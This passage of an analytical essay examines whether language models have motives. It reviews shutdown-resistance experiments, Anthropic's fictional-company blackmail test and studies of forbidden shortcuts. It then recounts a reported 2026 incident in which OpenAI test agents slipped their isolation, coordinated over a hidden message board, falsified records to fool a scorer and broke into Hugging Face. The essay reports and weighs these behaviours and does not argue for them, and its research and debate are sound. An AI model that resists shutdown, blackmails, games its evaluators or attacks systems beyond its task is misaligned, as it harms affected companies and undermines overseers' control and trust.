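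In another test, the user threatened to use the correct answer to a multiple-choice question to produce a biological weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter alone would look like a clever attempt to mislead a terrorist, but no competent deceiver would add the explanation. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably trying to combine a refusal with the instruction to reply with one letter, though they allow that it may have been attempting deception badly.

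The prompt can also change the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It then claimed to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. In scenes like the one under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what it believed about itself, so its false claim was not a lie.

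Researchers therefore can't measure a belief in one conversation and assume that the model keeps it in the next. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest asking about the belief in the same run, since for the best models a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. But this works only while the model answers honestly. If it is keeping up a lie, researchers can't trust its answers to further questions.

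Reading the model's written reasoning can help, because an explicit plan to mislead someone is usually enough to establish deception. However, a model may leave out its real reasons. If researchers took all their examples from written plans, they might also build a detector that recognises talk of deception but misses deception the model doesn't mention. Smith and colleagues recommend making small changes to the situation and watching which ones affect the behaviour, as one would with the dog.

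### Should people speak of what a model wants?

Some writers reject intentional language for AI altogether because of these difficulties. The computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) that attributing goals and agency to language models is a category mistake. He says a model produces text, but only people can judge whether the text is correct, make it count as a reason, and answer for the consequences. If a shop's chatbot writes "I promise you a refund", the chatbot has promised nothing, although the shop may owe the customer money. On this view, even more capable models could not make commitments, because a commitment requires a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you.

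Fenoglio's argument is strongest on responsibility, and it gives developers reason not to blame their products. But it doesn't show that attributing goals to machines is useless for prediction. A chess computer can't make a promise or be held responsible for breaking one, but a player who expects it to defend its queen will usually be right. Fenoglio himself says that no evidence about behaviour could meet his criterion, so such evidence can't support the criterion either.

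Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think advanced AI is likely to wipe out humanity, hold that treating a system as a "mere machine" can mislead as badly as treating it as human. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that AIs will turn on people because they resent working without pay. They also reject the picture of an AI that carries on like a runaway lawnmower, unaware that its operators wanted something else. In their view, a sufficiently capable AI would know what its operators wanted but would be dangerous because it wouldn't care.

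Their main example is Kasparov. In 1989 he called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous. In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way that he thought no computer would, and won the game. Kasparov still won the match, and wrote afterwards that he had done so by working out the computer's priorities and avoiding positions that gave it a concrete goal to calculate towards, but he lost to it the following year.

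The story shows that a low opinion of machines can lead to bad predictions, though one player's experience can't show which mistake is more common. It also doesn't prove that intentional language is necessary. Kasparov's successful tactic in 1996 used both stances, because he asked what the computer was trying to do and relied on knowing how it calculated. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly want people to look at how an AI is made as well as how it behaves. They are content to say that an AI behaves "as though" it wants things, whatever it feels.

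The philosopher Christian List goes further in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He answers the objection that talk of an AI's goals is only a useful shorthand for what its algorithms do. A person's behaviour can also be described in terms of neurons, but she may still have gone to the polling station because she wanted to vote. List argues that if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, and especially if no other explanation does as well, this is evidence that it really is an agent, just as physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much. Unlike Dennett, he treats this explanatory success as an indicator of agency and not its definition, in the way that a driving licence indicates the ability to drive but is not the ability itself.

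Successfully predicting something by treating it as an agent is weaker evidence that it is one when another explanation works better. The electrician who told Dennett what lightning wants had a useful way of thinking about it, but physics explains lightning better, so his success is poor evidence that lightning is an agent. For the most capable language models, Smolin and Wilder's results give List some support on beliefs, because one number predicted answers across different fields. They give less support on goals, because the researchers supplied those. List's definitions of belief and desire, like Dennett's, do not mention experience.

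All these writers argue about whether models have goals, but a system might be dangerous without any. The short story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a language model with no wants, no memory and no plans of its own. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When he asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it to write code for each idea, and run the code.

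The owner doesn't run the program. If he had, it might, in the story, have crashed, placed too many orders, or grown into a mass of programs that improved one another and pursued paperclips without limit. The model produced the program because it was good at finding answers that work, and programs that pursue a goal are often effective, not because anything in the model wanted this outcome.

This is fiction, and its worst ending requires several large steps that nobody has shown to be likely. But the first step needs only a model that can write code and an owner who runs that code. The program would try one idea after another, so if someone blocked its orders at one shop, it might try the next. The model and the running program together could be an adversary, even though the model alone would not be. An engineer who was satisfied that the model had no goals would still need to check what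 people were connecting it to.

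## Models that resist shutdown: survival motive or unfinished task

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Researchers have since argued over three descriptions of this behaviour: that the model wants to survive, that it only wants to finish the work that a shutdown would interrupt, or that it misunderstood what its users wanted. All three fit the same behaviour, but they lead to different predictions about what the model will do once the work is done.

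### Maths problems with an interruption

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the journal version of the study, describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked in an isolated computer environment, requesting and solving simple maths problems one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and carried on.

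Resistance to shutdown varied widely between models and with the instructions they received. Reviewing the figures for the three most capable models in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when the prompt only told them to complete the task. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the instruction specified that it applied even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction".

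Those instructions were in the user's message. Schlatter and colleagues also tried putting them in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. To their surprise, models were consistently less likely to obey them there. At worst, a model interfered with shutdown in 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

Thorstad thinks the problem is largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the trials with an explicit instruction about shutdown. But without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people who set a model to work won't always think to mention shutdown.

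### Reading the model's reasoning

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model was only trying to save its work. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when it was told to allow shutdown. In the other 16%, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to find a way to complete the task, or at least avoid losing its progress.

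The team then told Gemini that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and explained how to allow it. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. A participant in a one-week BlueDot project later repeated part of this with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt and in none of 100 with a prompt modelled on DeepMind's. The true rate with the second prompt could still be as high as about 3%, but the results confirm that the wording makes a large difference.

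Gemini also seems to have treated the shutdown as possibly unreal. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the instruction, it raised the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did, and that the results were stronger evidence of a risk of accidents than of a model with aims of its own.

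### Separating the motives

The effect of the wording is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it first appears. Let *t* be the strength of a model's tendency to finish its task, *s* the strength of its tendency to stay on for its own sake, and *w* the weight it gives to an instruction to allow shutdown. The model resists when:

*t* + *s* > *w*

Suppose only the unfinished task leads model A to resist shutdown (*t* = 6, *s* = 0), and only a motive to stay on leads model B to resist (*t* = 0, *s* = 6). If a vague instruction has a weight *w* of 5, both models resist. If a clearer one has a weight of 10, both comply. Rewording the instruction changes *w*, so researchers can't use it to tell the models apart, however many trials they run.

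A model that resists shutdown only to finish its task should comply once the task is done, even if the instruction is vague, while a model with a survival motive should still resist. DeepMind's team tested this by going back to the original, vague wording but asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each.

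This is good evidence that none of the three has a strong survival drive, at least in this setting, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. If *t* and *s* are both 3, the model resists an instruction with a weight of 5 while it is working and obeys it afterwards. Without the weak survival drive, it would have obeyed both times. DeepMind's team accepted that the models might have a mild preference for survival, but thought the test too sensitive to wording to measure it.

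Another approach is to make survival seem more important. According to ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive*, models were most likely to resist when Palisade told them "you will never run again". Despite the headline, Palisade offered a survival drive as only one of three possible explanations, along with ambiguous instructions and the final stages of training. A model that will never run again also can't finish its maths problems, so the warning could increase *t* as well as *s*. A better test would be to tell the model that it will never run again but that another system will finish the problems.

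DeepMind's team told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. All of the models still complied, but the prompt had also told them to prioritise shutdown over everything else. If *w* was already very large, a moderate increase in *s* would have made no difference.

The table compares what each explanation predicts with what the researchers observed.

| Change to the test | Survival drive | Task completion | Misread instruction | Observed |
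| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt gives shutdown priority | Little change if the drive is strong | Less resistance if instructions outweigh the task | No resistance | 0% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini; 2% in Grok 4 |
| Shutdown comes after the task | Resistance continues | No resistance | No resistance | 0% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini |
| Model will never run again | More resistance | More resistance if it could otherwise have resumed the task | No change | More resistance in Palisade's tests; none in DeepMind's, where shutdown had priority |
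| Instruction moves to the system prompt | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Could change either way | More resistance |

Task completion fits these results best, and misreading probably contributed in Gemini's case. The explanations are compatible, because a model that misreads an instruction gives it too little weight and carries on with its task. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to explain, because misreading can't easily account for a shutdown resistance rate of 67% after the prompt said that shutdown mattered more than finishing, and DeepMind's team didn't include Grok 4 in the test with a finished task.

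Researchers can also remove the unfinished task. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model judges whether new software should replace old. The model plays the system already in use in one version and its potential replacement in the other. The researchers count a model as biased towards its own survival if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. This separates a survival motive from the drive to complete a task, though a model might also defend its position because it is playing a part, as in the deception experiments.

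### Staying on for this task or for any task

Palisade's researchers partly agreed with DeepMind's team. One Palisade researcher replied that Palisade had never claimed the models had a survival drive, and that it also thought the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. He added that a similar instruction giving shutdown priority had not eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. He also argued that, with so many possible prompts, someone can always find one that removes a particular behaviour, and that finding it does little to explain why the behaviour occurred.

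Other critics thought the original instruction was clear enough. One compared it to telling someone about to take a maths quiz not to stop anybody from taking their pen. Few people would then hide the pen. A member of DeepMind's team answered that the situation was more like an escape room where a voice announces that picking up the key will end the game early. A player might well take the announcement as part of the puzzle. Gemini's written doubts support this comparison, but they aren't entirely reassuring, because a model that mistook a test for a puzzle might one day mistake a real shutdown for one too.

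The two sides also disagreed about how reassuring the task-completion explanation is. Staying on to finish a task is an instrumental goal, one pursued because it serves another goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, because they help with a wide range of final goals.

A member of DeepMind's team distinguished between a model that stays on to finish the task it has just received and one that tends to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thought the first was enough to explain the results. If he is right, a developer could control such a model by telling it that allowing shutdown always takes priority over the task. A critic replied that the distinction matters less than it seems, because a model that works out in each new task that it can't succeed once it is off will resist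 shutdown every time, even if no drive to survive carries over between tasks.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, identifies a gap in arguments like the critic's, which is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. In the terms used above, a large *t* leads to resistance only if it exceeds *w*. In the shutdown trials, one sentence was enough to outweigh the unfinished task for GPT-5, while Grok 4 needed much stronger wording.

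*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether models behave this way because it is useful. The researchers gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually forbade. In one task, a model could keep a service running by taking credits from another team without approval. Other tasks involved a machine or training run that was due to shut down. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those cases.

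Making the official procedure impossible to complete raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Adding language about the model's own existence to a prompt that already described the task as critical lowered the rate by only 0.5 percentage points. When policy allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in under 1% if it didn't.

These results fit task completion much better than survival as an explanation. However, only some of the tasks involved a shutdown, and shortcuts were so rare that the researchers could have missed a small effect of the existential language. A blocked official route also didn't force a model to break the rules. In the credits task, GLM-5.1 took the credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete.

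### Stopping newer models in the middle of their work

A series of easy maths problems with an announced shutdown is an odd situation. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead used records of AI systems doing programming work, some of it for real developers. They inserted a request to stop at different points and recorded how seven newer models responded in 63,000 tests. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that an authorised operator had sent the request.

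Most of the models nearly always stopped. The average rate of non-compliance was 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% in the three sets of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate for any one set, at 11.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Some models that didn't stop gave the unfinished task as their reason. Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair and not yet submitted it. In another test, Kimi was notified that it had used 95% of its computing allowance and must stop immediately. It replied that it needed to apply the fix quickly before running out, apparently treating the order to stop as a deadline. But these are only the reasons the models gave, and on one set of tasks about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

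Models were least likely to carry on when the message said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the work. This is some further evidence that they resist shutdown in order to finish the task. But that message didn't mention switching anything off, so a model with a survival drive might have complied as well.

Two other messages from the tests based on real developers' work allow a more useful comparison. Models failed to comply 2.7% of the time when politely asked to stop the task, and 0.4% of the time when told that a human overseer had ordered the model to "terminate immediately". A model trying to survive should have resisted the second message more. The comparison is imperfect because the second message also sounded more authoritative, and nearly all of the non-compliance with the first came from Qwen.

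A refusal to stop can also be justified, because the request might be fake. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. They then hid fake requests in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 stopped for one of 32, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a low rate of non-compliance with genuine requests, stopped for 26. Counting every refusal as a sign of a survival drive would make Gemini look safer, even though any outsider who could plant a file could probably stop it.

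The tests have two gaps that matter for judging motives. A model that persuaded its operator never to send a request would count as perfectly compliant. Biyani and colleagues also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so the results don't show what a model would do to protect a goal it acquired in training.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

In Anthropic's best-known experiment on this subject, run in 2025, researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Nolan (2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately limited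 the models to a choice between failure and harm, and that real situations would usually offer other options.

In one version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Because they had hardly any task left to protect, this is better evidence of a survival motive than anything in the maths trials. But some models didn't believe the emails about the replacement, and others reasoned that losing them would be bad for the company. Anthropic's researchers couldn't determine how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation.

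The company later proposed a different explanation in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers think that the safety training of Claude 4 models had covered mostly conversations, not situations where a model acts by itself, and that the model treated the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

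heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test. A perfect score on a famous test is limited evidence, though. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, but that it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike them. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, still found newer models from several companies secretly altering work or helping users to commit fraud in simulations, although the researchers had searched deliberately for such failures.

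In *The Ghost in the Grammar*, the philosopher Mariana Lins Costa (2026) argues that the experiment itself was at fault because human categories shaped its design. Critics of intentional language usually object to how people describe a model's behaviour. Engineers call a model "agentic" when they connect it to software that gives it tasks and tools. Costa thinks the word brings in an assumption of agency that researchers later "discover" in their results. Anthropic also compared a misaligned model to a trusted employee who begins to work against the company.

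Her criticism is persuasive for the blackmail test. A story with a threatened employee, a guilty secret and no good way out suggests a particular ending, and the explanation offered by Kutasov and colleagues partly supports her. Her criticism applies much less to the tests by Biyani and colleagues, which took records of ordinary work and added only a request to stop. Even a model that is only continuing a story can do real damage if somebody has given it a real email account.

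### Choosing a remedy

An operator who needs a system off immediately, and can cut its power or withdraw its access from outside, should do so whether the system is trying to survive or to finish a task. Whether switching it off could wrong the system is a separate moral question. The motive matters only if the operator has to rely on the system's cooperation. In that case, if the system is trying to finish a task, it may help to tell it that nobody needs the work any more.

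A developer who wants to prevent the next case needs to know why the model resisted. If it misread its instructions, clearer wording may be enough. If it puts its task first, the developer could train it to treat stopping as an acceptable result and give it a way to report that it can't finish. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried something similar with two Gemini models whose official route was blocked. The models took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

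Neither remedy would be reliable against a strong survival drive, because the model would still have a reason to resist when its instructions were clear and its work was done. The developer would need to change the model's training and prevent it from tampering with the shutdown mechanism. But Thorstad argues that some designs intended to guarantee shutdown make a model worse at its work, which would be a needless loss if the model had no survival drive. Before adopting such a design, a developer could ask the model to shut down after it has finished a task and see whether it still resists.

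## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 and the dispute over the word "rogue"

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that someone had broken into its systems. Its staff could tell that the attack was carried out by AI agents, which are copies of a language model that can act by themselves, for example by running commands on a computer. They could not tell whose agents they were or what they were after. Four days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, discovered that the agents were its own. Researchers studying why a model resisted shutdown can repeat the trial with a new prompt, but Hugging Face had to work from a log of what the attacker had already done.

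### What the defenders assumed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to "an autonomous agent framework" that took many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on. It thought the attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's restrictions or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face seems to have pictured an outsider who had chosen a model to carry out the attack.

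Hugging Face was right that the attacker was autonomous. Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, later described the first signs at Slush, a technology conference in Helsinki. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, the security team saw many simultaneous attempts. Some looked clumsy, but their number soon showed the team that this was not an ordinary human attack. The team was reasoning about how the attacker worked, which is closer to the design stance than the intentional stance.

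The company responded by using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which it estimated took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It then switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2.

Hugging Face was wrong about where the attacker's model came from, since its developer was running the agents in a test. The mistake seems to have done little harm. The company fixed the vulnerability in its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, and it would have had to do all this whoever the attacker was.

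The companies identified the attacker through a request about credentials, not by working out its motive. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July for help in cancelling some credentials it had found while investigating a breach of its own systems. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Thinking about motive might have identified the attacker sooner. If the log showed that the agents were looking for material about a particular cybersecurity test, the people running that test were the obvious suspects.

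The assumption that the attacker was cunning may also have influenced how Hugging Face read the log. The company's disclosure mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the attacker was trying to mislead it. But the company later said that most of the attacker's 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026), so some of the apparent decoys may have been failures. Kasparov may have made a similar mistake when he saw a purpose in Deep Blue's pointless move.

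### What the investigators found

The fullest account of the agents' motives is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which three outside researchers published on 26 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. The investigation officially covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards.

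OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, known as a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

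In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, concluding that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly hoped to learn how their work would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so most of them had little need to steal it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

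The belief (in Dennett's sense) was false. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of this kind, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. An observer who assumed they were rational and well informed would have expected them to do that and stop. Dennett's method can still explain the attack, because the agents had a sensible source for their belief, the test's own paper, but the observer would have had to know they had read it.

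The investigators also had an AI system list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system could list several reasons for each agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
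| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program in the agent's own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures add up to 186, so at least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both reasons. Hugging Face's reading was more incomplete than wrong. When the AI system had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators warn that these two were often hard to tell apart. The agents in this sample joined an attack already under way, and the ones that started it may have had different reasons.

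Over 90% of the agents active on the message board at this stage joined in. One that didn't had judged another agent's actions malicious and decided to stay out. Another kept using stolen credentials but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because it saw a large ethical risk in doing so. This fits Fortune's report that every destructive command the attacker sent to the company's cloud systems requested only a simulation. More often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

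Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to these findings. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, some of which they didn't catch for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They didn't have time to check the reasons in the table closely, and they couldn't question the internal model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

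The percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding about the scorer, which also rests on what the agents did. They already had a way to produce the flags but spent days working on ways to make them look legitimate, which would have been pointless if their only goal had been to get the answers.

### Did the agents go rogue?

Many journalists wrote that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collected some of the early coverage, including a joke by the Associated Press that James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, had warned us. By September the Associated Press was warning journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's October article *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*.

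Some critics of the word "rogue" say that the agents only did their job. The day after OpenAI traced the attack, Mogull (2026) wrote in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* that the AI had acted to achieve its defined objective and had not turned on us. The title goes too far, because the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it did anything else. The agents went to great trouble to get round this, so they did what OpenAI asked only if OpenAI asked them to pass by any means. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, makes the point more carefully in the university's *What Went Wrong*, where he says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless someone has explicitly trained them not to.

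Even if the explanation passes the test, it doesn't cover everything the agents did. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agreed to end its run early with a very large part of its computing budget left, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to nil and the sacrifice was therefore rational. An agent with a strong survival drive would presumably have refused. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this behaviour. But if "the objective they were given" also includes helping strangers to cheat, it has come to mean whatever the agents turned out to do, and it explains as little as the ambitions attributed to Dennett's lectern.

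The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio objects to "rogue" for a different reason. In *Models Don't Go Rogue* (Cybernetic Forests), he argues that the word hides three human decisions: OpenAI turned off the models' safety mechanisms, set them impossible tasks and left them a route to the internet. He reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Part of this difference may arise because agents with easy tasks finish before they find the message board, but the difference is still good evidence that the impossible tasks mattered.

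He overstates, though, when he writes that OpenAI turned off all the safety mechanisms. Wijk and colleagues mention only that it had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyberattack filters. As far as they understood, neither model was a "helpful-only" version, one trained to follow instructions without refusing. Some agents hesitated on ethical grounds, which also suggests that some of the safety training remained.

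Salvaggio also points out that the 1,200 agents were mostly one model run many times, not 1,200 independent minds, so their similar ideas aren't surprising. For example, the investigators' report describes two agents that invented personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart, the second apparently without copying the first.

But similarity doesn't explain how quickly the attack grew. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% in a matter of hours after one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Suppose that each of 1,000 identical agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in. If they can't communicate, one of them will get in on average. If they share everything they find, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

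1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

All 1,000 can then follow it, so the average number that get in rises from one to about 630. Coordination in this sense does not require consciousness, and the calculation is the same if the agents are called a "stochastic flock", Salvaggio's preferred term. Coordination also matters for a company that runs many copies of a model and expects their mistakes to be scattered, because copies that can pass each other messages may all make the same mistake at once.

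In the Columbia Journalism Review column, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. She writes that the child had "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation" and hadn't gone wild or escaped containment. This is a fair objection to melodramatic language but an odd one to attributing motives, since she attributes one herself. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, which is about generative AI in general, goes further and denies that such systems can intend anything. That may be right if intending requires experience, but defenders would still need a word for what led the agents to try one route after another.

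Some people who defend the word "rogue" mean little by it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) applies it because the agents got into Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval, and notes that the model itself never left OpenAI's computers. The word is accurate in that sense, but it would also fit a parked lorry whose brakes fail. Unlike the lorry, the agents looked for ways round an obstacle when Hugging Face rejected some of their requests for seeming to come from bots. This makes them adversaries by the definition used for the missile, whether or not they were rogue.

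The technology newsletter Platformer replied to the critics in July with *A big week for AI denialism*. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them, and that people whose servers are under attack probably won't care whether the attacker is sentient. Both points are right. But some critics thought the attack was a marketing stunt, while others, like Salvaggio, accept that it happened and want to know who made it possible. "Denialism" is a poor name for the second view. The columnist also writes more about how alarming the attack was than about the decisions that led to it.

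Cotra and her fellow investigators provide the best evidence that the incident involved more than a badly secured test. Agents gave one another assignments, and about 7% of the transcripts contain records that agents had falsified. The examples the investigators found were small trials in an effort to make illegitimate flags look legitimate to the scorer. This effort comes close to the clear example of strategic deception that the Google DeepMind researchers said the field lacked, because the agents wrote down what they wanted the scorer to conclude and why. They rarely wrote about deceiving people. About 700 agents broke into a real company, though their motives may have gone no further than succeeding at a test and helping one another succeed at it.

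### Containing the attack

Knowing the motive would have made little difference to how Hugging Face stopped the attack. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* lists the usual remedies, such as giving each account only the access it needs and replacing credentials often, and says AI's involvement doesn't change them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By then most of the others had stopped, many of them at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something at OpenAI's end had shut them down.

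The agents were trying to fool a scorer that nobody was using, so in theory a one-sentence message telling them to hand in their flags might have ended the attack. But Hugging Face would have needed to know about the agents' mistake, and the agents would have needed to treat the message as genuine. Cancelling a password works even if neither condition is met. Knowing whose agents they were would have been more useful, since OpenAI could have switched them off.

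A partly correct theory could even have done harm. If Hugging Face had decided during the attack that the agents were seeking only test solutions, it might have concentrated on protecting those. But 66 of the 100 agents in the sample were seeking credentials and infrastructure more broadly.

### Predicting the next one

Motives are more useful for working out who might be attacked next. If the agents wanted solutions, the likely targets are organisations that store solutions. If they wanted to understand the scoring, the likely targets also include anyone who might hold records of earlier tests or run part of the scoring system. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* advises security managers to think of their companies as possible shortcuts. An agent might attack a company that has nothing worth stealing because it happens to stand between the agent and its goal.

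According to the article, this is most likely when the task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and harm to others does not affect the score. These conditions are part of the test's design, but they help to predict an attack only if one assumes that the agents are trying to pass.

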